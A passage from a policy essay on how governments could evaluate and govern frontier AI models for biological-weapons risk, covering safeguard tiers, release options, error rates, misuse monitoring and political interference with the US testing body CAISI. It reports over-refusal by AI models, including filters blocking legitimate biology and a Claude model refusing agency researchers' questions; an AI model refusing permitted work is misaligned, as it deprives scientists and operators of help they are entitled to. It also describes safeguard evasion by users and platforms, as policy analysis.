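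GovAI wants developers to assess each major deployment configuration separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, so a single verdict would be wrong for at least one of them. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators should test AI agents together with their tools and check whether someone can interrupt the agent after a failed step.

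Requirements should also get stricter within a tier as uplift increases. Under Anthropic's scheme, a model that barely reaches CB-1 and one just short of CB-2 get the same label, although the second may be far more useful to an attacker. A rising scale would have given Anthropic a written basis for the middle tier it improvised for Fable. Developers would also have to report how they reassess their safeguards when somebody discovers a new weakness.

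GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are not a complete way of judging safeguards. Current evaluations focus on the model itself and pay less attention to account checks and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would rate a whole deployment against different kinds of attacker. These would be the nearest AI equivalent to biosafety levels, since they grade containment separately from hazard. Combining the scores is difficult because an average could hide poor account checks behind excellent monitoring, while using the lowest score would ignore how one layer backs up another. It would be more informative to test the whole deployment as an attacker would meet it.

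A government would also have to define its top level before any model reached it. Stelling and colleagues found that the Emirati company G42 had defined deployment measures in detail for the first three of its four levels but not for the highest.

### The possible decisions

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), developers use biological test results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans. An authority with the legal power to hold back a model would have five main options.

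| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Release | Even the reduced-safeguard version gives little uplift, and evaluators had enough time and access to find more |
| Release with conditions | The underlying model gives substantial uplift, but tested safeguards remove most of it, and the developer can monitor use and withdraw access |
| Trusted access only | Safeguards cannot reliably separate harmful from beneficial uses, but the developer can verify users whose work would benefit |
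| Delay | A specific test or repair could change the decision within a stated time |
| Refuse release | Uplift is severe, and neither safeguards nor vetting reduces the risk enough |

Fable 5 is an example of release with conditions, though its developer, Anthropic, set them itself. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted request, a less capable model, currently Opus 5, answers instead. This arrangement gave programmers and other users immediate access to the model, while biologists had to wait. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

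The safety of that arrangement depends on how the substitute model answers the blocked questions. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology tests. An authority should therefore examine the substitute's answers before accepting this kind of condition.

Other conditions could come from the protections Anthropic introduced for ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic manually vetted users who wanted access without the classifiers, paid people for reporting serious weaknesses, hired outside firms to look for leaked credentials, and prepared rapid responses. An authority could require all of these and check that they exist.

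Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted access, keeping it from general release and giving it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. For a model with comparable biological capabilities, the partners might be vaccine developers and public health laboratories.

Delaying a release is useful only if there is something to learn or fix in that time. An authority might wait eight weeks for a laboratory trial to finish, or two weeks for a developer to fix a classifier. It should state the question the delay is meant to answer and the date it ends, because a developer that does not know what it must show cannot use the time well.

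Refusing release altogether should require the strongest evidence, preferably from two independent teams. The refusal should apply to a particular configuration, so that the developer can return with better safeguards or a version that lacks the dangerous capability. SecureBio points out that policymakers haven't yet decided who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Policymakers should decide this in advance, so that officials don't have to improvise as they did over Fable.

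The authority has fewer options with open-weight models. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring, revocation and output filters depend on the developer controlling the model. The authority would therefore have to base its decision on the test results for the reduced-safeguard version.

### Wrong results and the burden of proof

Any test will sometimes clear a dangerous model and flag a harmless one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of submitted models truly cross a tier boundary. The test catches 70 per cent of those and correctly clears 90 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

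| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly over the line | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Truly below it | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| **Total** | **220** | **780** | **1,000** |

About 8 per cent of the cleared models (60 of 780) and about 64 per cent of the flagged models (140 of 220) are over the threshold. With 20 major releases a year, the authority would wrongly clear about one model a year and wrongly flag one or two.

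A stricter pass mark would catch more of the dangerous models and restrict more of the harmless ones. If the test caught 90 per cent of the dangerous models but cleared only 70 per cent of the harmless ones, it would miss 20 models instead of 60 and wrongly flag 240 instead of 80. Officials have to choose between the two pass marks by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake, which is a political judgement as much as a scientific one.

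The same comparison helps to decide who should bear the burden of proof. Restricting a model is worthwhile if:

P(over the line) × cost of wrongly releasing it > P(below the line) × cost of wrongly restricting it

For a flagged model in the first example, restriction is worthwhile unless a wrongful restriction is more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrongful release (140 ÷ 80). Few people would consider it that much worse when the possible harm is a pandemic, so the developer of a flagged model should have to show that its safeguards are adequate. For a cleared model, restriction is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than 12 times as bad as a wrongful restriction (720 ÷ 60).

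Someone who fears a pandemic might accept even the second ratio and restrict every model, which would make the test pointless. Whether to restrict a cleared model should depend on how burdensome the restriction is. Monitoring and incident reporting impose little burden, so an authority could reasonably require them for cleared models too. Keeping a model from the public is a much greater burden, and the authority should have to produce new evidence before doing this to a cleared model.

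Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a model harmless. If failing to rule out harm always justifies restriction, no amount of testing will satisfy a cautious official. The authority should therefore say beforehand which tests count, what results would suffice, and how much uncertainty it will accept. Even then, the decision will require some judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2, but finds that the company relied largely on subjective evidence. It calls for independent verification and warns that evaluations of this depth will probably be inadequate for more powerful models.

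A developer that disagrees with a flag will want a second test, but a favourable second result should not win the appeal automatically. Suppose all 220 developers of flagged models appeal, and a second team's test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated errors. It would clear 72 of the 80 harmless models, but also 42 of the 140 dangerous ones. About 37 per cent of the cleared models would therefore be dangerous, a higher share than among untested models. Including the 60 that the first test missed, 102 of the 200 dangerous models would escape restriction.

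An appeal panel should weigh both results together. The developer could point to a specific mistake, such as a faulty marking scheme, the wrong version of the model, or a comparison group that lacked ordinary search tools. It could also accept the result and offer stronger safeguards. Panel members should have had no part in the first examination and should hold the clearances needed to read classified questions. A deadline of perhaps 15 working days would limit the harm from a mistaken flag, and the restrictions would stay in place until the panel rules. A developer could then challenge an unfair procedure in court without asking a judge to reassess the biology.

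No developer will appeal against a mistaken clearance. The authority could correct some of these errors by letting other agencies and outside scientists request a new examination and by retesting a random sample of cleared models. Retesting all 780 in the example would catch 42 of the 60 dangerous ones but also flag another 72 harmless models.

### The cost to legitimate biology

Scientists would bear much of the harm from wrongful restriction. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about growing pathogens or purifying toxins would hinder both kinds of work.

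Fable 5's broad filters drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Before the August update, Anthropic consulted experts, described permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, then checked that it still triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The update mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Anthropic said at the time that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 per cent fall in blocked biology requests is therefore a poor measure of how much the change helped laboratory scientists.

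BioTIER, the set of 542 test prompts from Marshall and colleagues, measures whether a model refuses too much as well as too little. A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused every question. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a study of 32 models, which found that those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones.

BioTIER's harmless prompts include general questions on subjects that sound dangerous, where a crude filter is most likely to make a mistake. The prompts also vary in tone and technical level, so a model cannot do well just by reacting to alarming words. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review before it was included. A public tracker reports how often leading models refuse the dangerous prompts and answer the harmless ones. An authority could set a minimum for each rate, requiring a developer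 to block nearly all of the most dangerous requests while answering nearly all of the harmless ones.

A good BioTIER score would still not be enough for release. Its prompts are direct requests for information, whereas an agent may encounter a hazard only partway through a long task. BioSecBench-Refusal, which Marshall and colleagues describe as concurrent work, covers this case with 46 tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard and 61 routine ones. An authority would need both kinds of test for any model that can carry out research on its own.

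The middle set of BioTIER prompts is suitable for verified scientists but not for the general public, so a developer that follows this grading has to know who is asking. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. The programme offers a less restricted service to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, after checks including their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier for vetted organisations that want to use the company's main models. GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

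In May 2026 OpenAI added a biodefence programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers working on early detection, screening and pandemic preparedness. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems to screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also works with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

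These programmes are a better answer for biologists than blocking them or removing the filters for everyone. However, a small university laboratory may have no service agreement and nobody to handle the paperwork, and a scientist who uses three companies' models may have to pass three sets of checks. SecureBio wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default. A government could add an accreditation that every developer accepted. In the United States, the accreditation could begin with laboratories in the Select Agent Program, whose staff have already passed FBI checks.

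Verified users would still need supervision. GovAI recommends "compensating oversight" wherever a developer relaxes restrictions on the model. A vetted virologist might have fewer questions blocked in return for keeping fuller records of their work and accepting regular reviews.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues after the evaluators have finished, and it can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single conversation. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that might also support weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, though CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* could give readers the impression that the company had caught people building weapons.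 Anthropic withholds the names of the scientists' institutions and countries.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company does not offer its models. It banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

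Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models because of the filters on stronger ones. The company judged that the two models had provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In the third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filters did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

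The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. The filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these researchers were designing new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country might have broken no rule, so an authority would have to define biological misuse more clearly before requiring companies to report it.

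Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The review covered only a suspect group, so it cannot show how common worrying research is among all Claude users. Anthropic does not present the biological cases as evidence of an imminent attack, and none of them involved Fable or Mythos models.

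*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters article carried by Business Standard, reported some scepticism about the findings. Outsiders have good reason to be cautious, because only Anthropic has the conversations and it chose which cases to publish. A public authority with the right to inspect such records in confidence could check whether the company had described them fairly. It could also compare cases from several developers, which matters because the platform in the first case sent some requests to a competitor's model.

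Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities. The cases partly support this, since filters could not detect what the toxin researchers intended. But some of these scientists worked at credible institutions and might have passed a simple credential check. Vetting would have to cover the project, its funders and the institution's military links, and continue after approval.

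Monitoring also requires records. Some customers use services that keep no copy of their conversations, often for good reasons such as privacy or commercial secrecy. Anthropic now regards data retention as necessary for safe access in this field. An authority could require retention only for advanced biology rather than for every customer, keep the retention periods short, and restrict who may read the records.

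### Moving a model up or down

A model's tier should reflect what it can do, while the conditions on its release should also reflect how well its safeguards work. If the authority keeps the two separate, a developer can earn looser conditions by improving its filters, even though the underlying model is as capable as before. Anthropic's August update to Fable was a change of this kind.

The authority should raise a model's tier if a laboratory trial finds more uplift than the quick tests suggested, if new tools let the model complete tasks it previously could not, or if monitoring shows users getting help that evaluators thought the model could not give. If someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards, the authority should tighten conditions at once, but the tier stays the same if evaluators had already tested the model with its safeguards off.

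Lowering a model's tier requires evidence that the original assessment overstated the risk, such as results from a second team that repeated the tests with full access. The spread of equally capable free models does not justify a lower tier, but it weakens the case for restricting the model, so the authority might relax the conditions and explain why. Better vaccines or wider screening of DNA orders could also justify relaxing the conditions, because they make an attack less likely to succeed.

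Models should move up a tier faster than they move down. An authority could raise a model's tier provisionally on the day it receives serious evidence, then have 30 days to confirm the change. If it did not, the higher tier would lapse, so an understaffed agency could not keep a model restricted by never finishing its review.

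## Conflicts of interest and political control

Evaluators who find that a model is dangerous may upset the company that built it, the department that pays for the tests, or a president who wants American AI to lead. Any of them could make the model look safer without falsifying results, by shortening the tests, narrowing the questions or keeping the report unpublished.

### Developers who set the terms of their own tests

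Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides which version of a model the evaluators get, when they get it and what they may do with it. Handing over a model four days before launch leaves too little time for any study with participants, whatever the company's motives. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic promote independent evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access and dispense with their work. These firms also have only a handful of possible clients, which gives them good reason to avoid antagonizing developers.

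Outsiders also have trouble seeing the terms of testing agreements. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Charnock and colleagues documented good evidence that developers give evaluators too little time. There is no public evidence that a company has done this to hide a biological result, though outsiders would struggle to detect it.

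A statute could set minimum requirements for how long evaluators have access, which version of a model they test and how deep their access goes. An authority could also charge every developer a levy and choose the evaluator itself, so that no company could drop an evaluator over an unwelcome finding. Developers would then have to give people they had not chosen access to their most sensitive systems, and would probably volunteer less information about those systems.

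A developer may also offer free model credits or lend engineers. An evaluating body should pay for its own computing, because a company could let the credits run out during a test that might embarrass it. Paying would add to the costs of an agency that is already short of money. Borrowed engineers can help fix broken software, but they should not see the questions in advance or grade the answers.

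Evaluators who used to work for a developer are harder to avoid. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, lost his post as CAISI's director after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

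That antipathy is different from a conflict of interest. A rule against conflicts would apply to former employees of every developer, yet Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety. An ordinary ethics rule would have let Burns keep the job but barred him from decisions on Anthropic's models for, say, two years. Such a rule would also keep experts out of examinations of the systems they know best, and a small agency would notice their absence at once.

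### One agency that promotes and polices

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed them. At public hearings in the early 1970s, experts from the commission's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

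Five years after the split, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. Later critics complained instead that the regulator, with no duty to promote nuclear power, had little reason to approve it quickly. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

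NIH has a similar double role in biology, where it funds research on dangerous pathogens and also helps oversee it. Under a 2017 federal policy, the funding agency decided which proposals were risky enough to send to a special review committee, and NIH sent only a handful in the following years. Few proposals may have been dangerous, or NIH may have been reluctant to question work it wanted to fund. Outsiders could not tell which, because the committee worked largely in confidence. Senator Rand Paul has proposed giving such decisions to an independent board. That would remove the conflict but add another review, and the board would have to find reviewers who know the science as well as NIH's do.

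The U.S. Department of Commerce tells CAISI to evaluate AI models with the security agencies and also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI published a finding that an American model gave serious biological uplift, it would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules it is supposed to resist. There is no public evidence that this conflict has changed a result.

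Some lawmakers want to move CAISI to another department because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. But the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it has interests of its own. The Great American AI Act, the draft House bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have taken CAISI out of NIST but kept it in Commerce under the same Secretary. A fully separate agency would need its own lawyers, security staff and buildings, and take years to set up.

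An easier first step would be to give the work on foreign regulation to the Commerce Department's trade officials. CAISI would lose some influence over international standards, where its technical knowledge is useful, but its biologists could report a bad result without undermining their own office's diplomacy. The British government also mixes the aims. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and keeping it safe, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

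### The NSA as standard-setter and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists objects to another combination of roles in Executive Order 14409, the order on hacking capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation argues that nobody can catch errors because no outside expert is involved. An agency with both roles could set the threshold badly and never find out, or move it to get the result it wanted for a particular model. The Federation gives no example of either, and outsiders would be unlikely to find one while the standard and the results are secret.

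The Federation's remedy is to have the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres would examine the models, and security-cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which assessors test cloud-computing services before federal agencies authorise them. Under FedRAMP the cloud company normally pays its assessor, but the research centres do not depend on developers' money.

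An extra assessor takes time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. But even a few days spent handing over results would leave less time for testing in a 30-day window.

The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so a centre sponsored by the department would be checking part of its sponsor's work. For biology, the natural assessors are the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are centres of the same kind. One of them, Lawrence Livermore, already works with OpenAI on biodefence. It could still assess other companies' models, but another laboratory should probably assess OpenAI's.

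The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. If officials do control the lists, published criteria would let a rejected vaccine laboratory contest the decision. The criteria would also help impostors pose as qualified applicants, so officials would have to verify applicants' claims.

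### Governments as customers and opponents

A security agency that tests a model may want to use it. The agency then has a reason to preserve the model's capability and keep quiet about it, whereas a public health agency might want the developer to remove it. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the executive order put the NSA's director in charge of classifying such models. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but defensive programmes could still want a model that predicts which biological agents would be most dangerous. There is no public case of a security agency distorting a biological evaluation for this reason.

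The reverse problem arises when a government is in dispute with the developer whose models it tests. Harris and Cho describe one such case, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic later asked that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After talks broke down, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

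The courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority did not require hostile intent.

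The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since a model that refuses to work during an operation could get people killed. But biological evaluators testing safeguards look for the same kind of refusal that the Pentagon treats as unreliability. A developer could tighten refusals to satisfy one part of the government and lose its contracts with another. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites a supply chain risk designation. The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence that such designations deter developers from adopting biological safeguards. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply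 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still calling the company "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that coordinates federal AI policy. These conditions would give readers reason to doubt an unfavourable government finding about an Anthropic model, even if the scientists had done everything right.

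The best protection is to divide the work. Security agencies would supply intelligence, secure rooms and classified questions, while a civilian body would grade the answers and decide each model's tier. Officials who were buying from a developer, or fighting it in court, would take no part in decisions about its models. The agencies' procurement staff would have to repeat some tests, and the agencies might share less with a body they did not control. That loss would be tolerable for biology, because much of the necessary expertise is in civilian laboratories.

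### Political direction

Politicians can influence an evaluator by choosing its head, controlling what it publishes, or ignoring its findings. CAISI has experienced all three.

The Fable episode is the clearest example. Dawn reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the launch on 9 June. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lifted them on 30 June. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes as well as security concerns. One source suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak.

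Transformer describes the restriction as the outcome of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. These accounts come largely from unnamed people with reputations to protect, but they agree that test results did not settle the matter.

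Officials had already taken control of CAISI's publications. By 9 June, three days before the export controls, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not complete, since a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites a joint July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI. If officials published bad results about Chinese models and withheld those about American ones, the public would get a skewed picture even if every report were accurate. One example does not establish such a policy, and Khanna complains that CAISI also stopped reporting on propaganda in Chinese models.

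In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to answer informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the arrangement.

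British experience gives some support to those who favor close ties between a testing institute and the head of government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives her a way to deliver findings to the prime minister. Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI has. CAISI's distance from the White House did not protect it in June, when officials made the decision largely without it. But an informal reporting line could let the White House change CAISI's findings before anyone else sees them, and no published rule prevents that.

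Congress could keep the benefits of access by requiring CAISI to send its findings to the White House and the relevant committees on the same day. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law, making it harder to abolish or sideline. A director with a fixed term, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, would have more protection than Burns had. But a poor director would be difficult to replace, and the Trump administration has fought such protections in court. Elected leaders also have a legitimate role in weighing a pandemic risk against a model's benefits, because voters can remove them, unlike a virologist. A president should therefore be free to release a model against CAISI's advice, but should have to give reasons in writing.

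### Rivalry between allies

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Politico also cited a second person, and a British official later confirmed its report to Bloomberg, so there is good evidence that the request was made.

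It was a request, and no source describes a legal order behind it. But Anthropic had seen the government force Fable off the market three months earlier. The company did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all early access.

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. That argument has some force for hacking, where the government can repair its software before others learn about a weakness. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch, and an outbreak that began in Britain could reach the United States within days. A delay also postpones an independent check by a second team. A government might also want exclusive access for less public-spirited reasons,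 such as keeping a valuable capability from allies or protecting its companies from findings by foreign evaluators.

The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) attributes the news to the Telegraph. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is confident that UK AISI will be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

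A written agreement giving both governments access on the same day would be more durable. CAISI and UK AISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, and their joint work on Kimi K3 suggests they can cooperate quickly, at least on a Chinese model. But the United States would lose its head start, and each extra account or copy would give thieves another target. The two governments could reduce the risk of theft by sharing one secured interface and dividing the tests between them. Each should still repeat a few of the most important tests, because otherwise neither could check the other's work.

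### Publication and secrecy

Some findings about biological uplift would be dangerous to publish. A full report might contain hazardous questions, a model's correct answers, and the steps at which it helped people most. The success rates in each group, the model version, the time allowed and the resulting tier are much less useful to an attacker, though they could show which model to try first. Officials have often been more secretive than these risks require. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for reviewing models. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), the decision worried people in the industry because companies that officials had not briefed might decline to join a review they knew little about.

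The opposite extreme would be to publish the test data, as the government does for car safety. The Associated Press points out that federal testers crash cars into walls and release the results. Those results don't help anyone cause harm, but the results of biological tests could. For these tests, a government has three more limited ways to let others check its work.

| Method | Who checks | What they can check | Main weakness | Main cost |
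|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted summary | Anyone | Study design, success rates, uncertainty, tier | The agency chooses what to leave out | A skilled reader might infer some hazardous details |
| Cleared outside reviewers | A few scientists | Questions, answers and raw data | The government grants and withdraws clearances | Scarce specialists' time; more people holding secrets |
| Legislative oversight | Committee members and cleared staff | Dates, budgets, dismissals, reasons for decisions | Little expertise; party interests | Officials' time; a risk of leaks |

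Redacted summaries reach the most people, but redaction has gone badly in biology before. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave key details out of papers on altered influenza viruses. Officials found no practical way to give those details to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both papers. An authority should therefore decide who will receive the full version of a report, and how, before it redacts the public one.

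Cleared reviewers can catch errors that readers of a summary cannot, such as a grader marking a wrong protocol as correct. They would be most valuable for a model close to a tier boundary, like Mythos 5, where another careful evaluator might disagree. Some reviewers should come from outside the agency's own list, and a national academy of sciences could nominate them. The public summary should record whether any reviewer dissented, since publishing a split vote reveals nothing about a pathogen.

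Legislators are better placed to investigate political interference than scientific error. A letter from UK AISI's director to a parliamentary committee made public the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. In Washington, Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to explain the removal of CAISI's directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports. His letter also shows the limits of legislative inquiry. It is inconsistent about whether Chris Fall, the second director, resigned or was ousted by the White House, and it deals mainly with Chinese models and does not cover biological tests. Khanna also wrote as a member of the minority party, which cannot normally issue subpoenas, though Democrats will gain that power in January.

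A government could use all three methods without publishing any test questions. For each full examination, the authority would release a summary on the day it announced its decision, with a reason for each category of information it removed. Reviewers would see the complete file when the model was near a boundary or when staff disagreed, and the relevant committees would receive both the file and any dissent. To delay a summary, officials would have to give the committees a reason and a publication date, so that a temporary pause like the one in June could not continue indefinitely.

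## Models and tools that escape the regime

A government could follow every recommendation so far and still examine only the models that developers within its reach hand over before release. Four kinds of system fall outside the regime: open-weight models, models from foreign companies, models that a company uses internally and never sells, and specialised biological tools too small to reach a compute trigger. Open-weight models limit the value of early access the most, because restricting a closed model achieves little once an open one can do the same things.

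### How far open-weight models trail

Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw it or see what people do with it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

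The four-month estimate of the gap is probably too low. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the old frontier in just 5 per cent of repeated statistical samples. Epoch AI's central estimates still put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Closed developers also hold back their most capable models, so the public comparison misses part of their lead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models in some private tests may have inflated that figure.

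An authority can use these estimates to work out how much time early access provides. The table shows the number of months between the end of an assumed 30-day examination and the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

| Basis for the lag | Lag | Warning if testing starts on release day | Warning if testing ends on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months |
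| UK AISI's hacking tests | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's figure, doubled to allow for private tests | 8 months | 7 months | 8 months |

Early access adds one month in each case, which matters most when the lag is short. The gain is sometimes smaller. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. With a four-month lag, an open-weight equivalent would appear in late August, about 19 weeks after SecureBio finished. Early access would account for only two of those weeks.

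None of these lags was measured on biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer. Safeguards may shorten it, because most people can use a closed model only with its filters on. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. An attacker might therefore get more help from an older open model than from a new closed one that refuses. But safeguards could also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and a closed model that does not answer biology questions gives them less to copy.

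The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. This test is only a loose guide to performance on cell culture work, but a novice in a laboratory also needs a model that can identify mistakes from a photograph. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers biology scores from nine companies over more than three years, could provide a better estimate. An authority could compare when the first closed model and the first open model reached each score.

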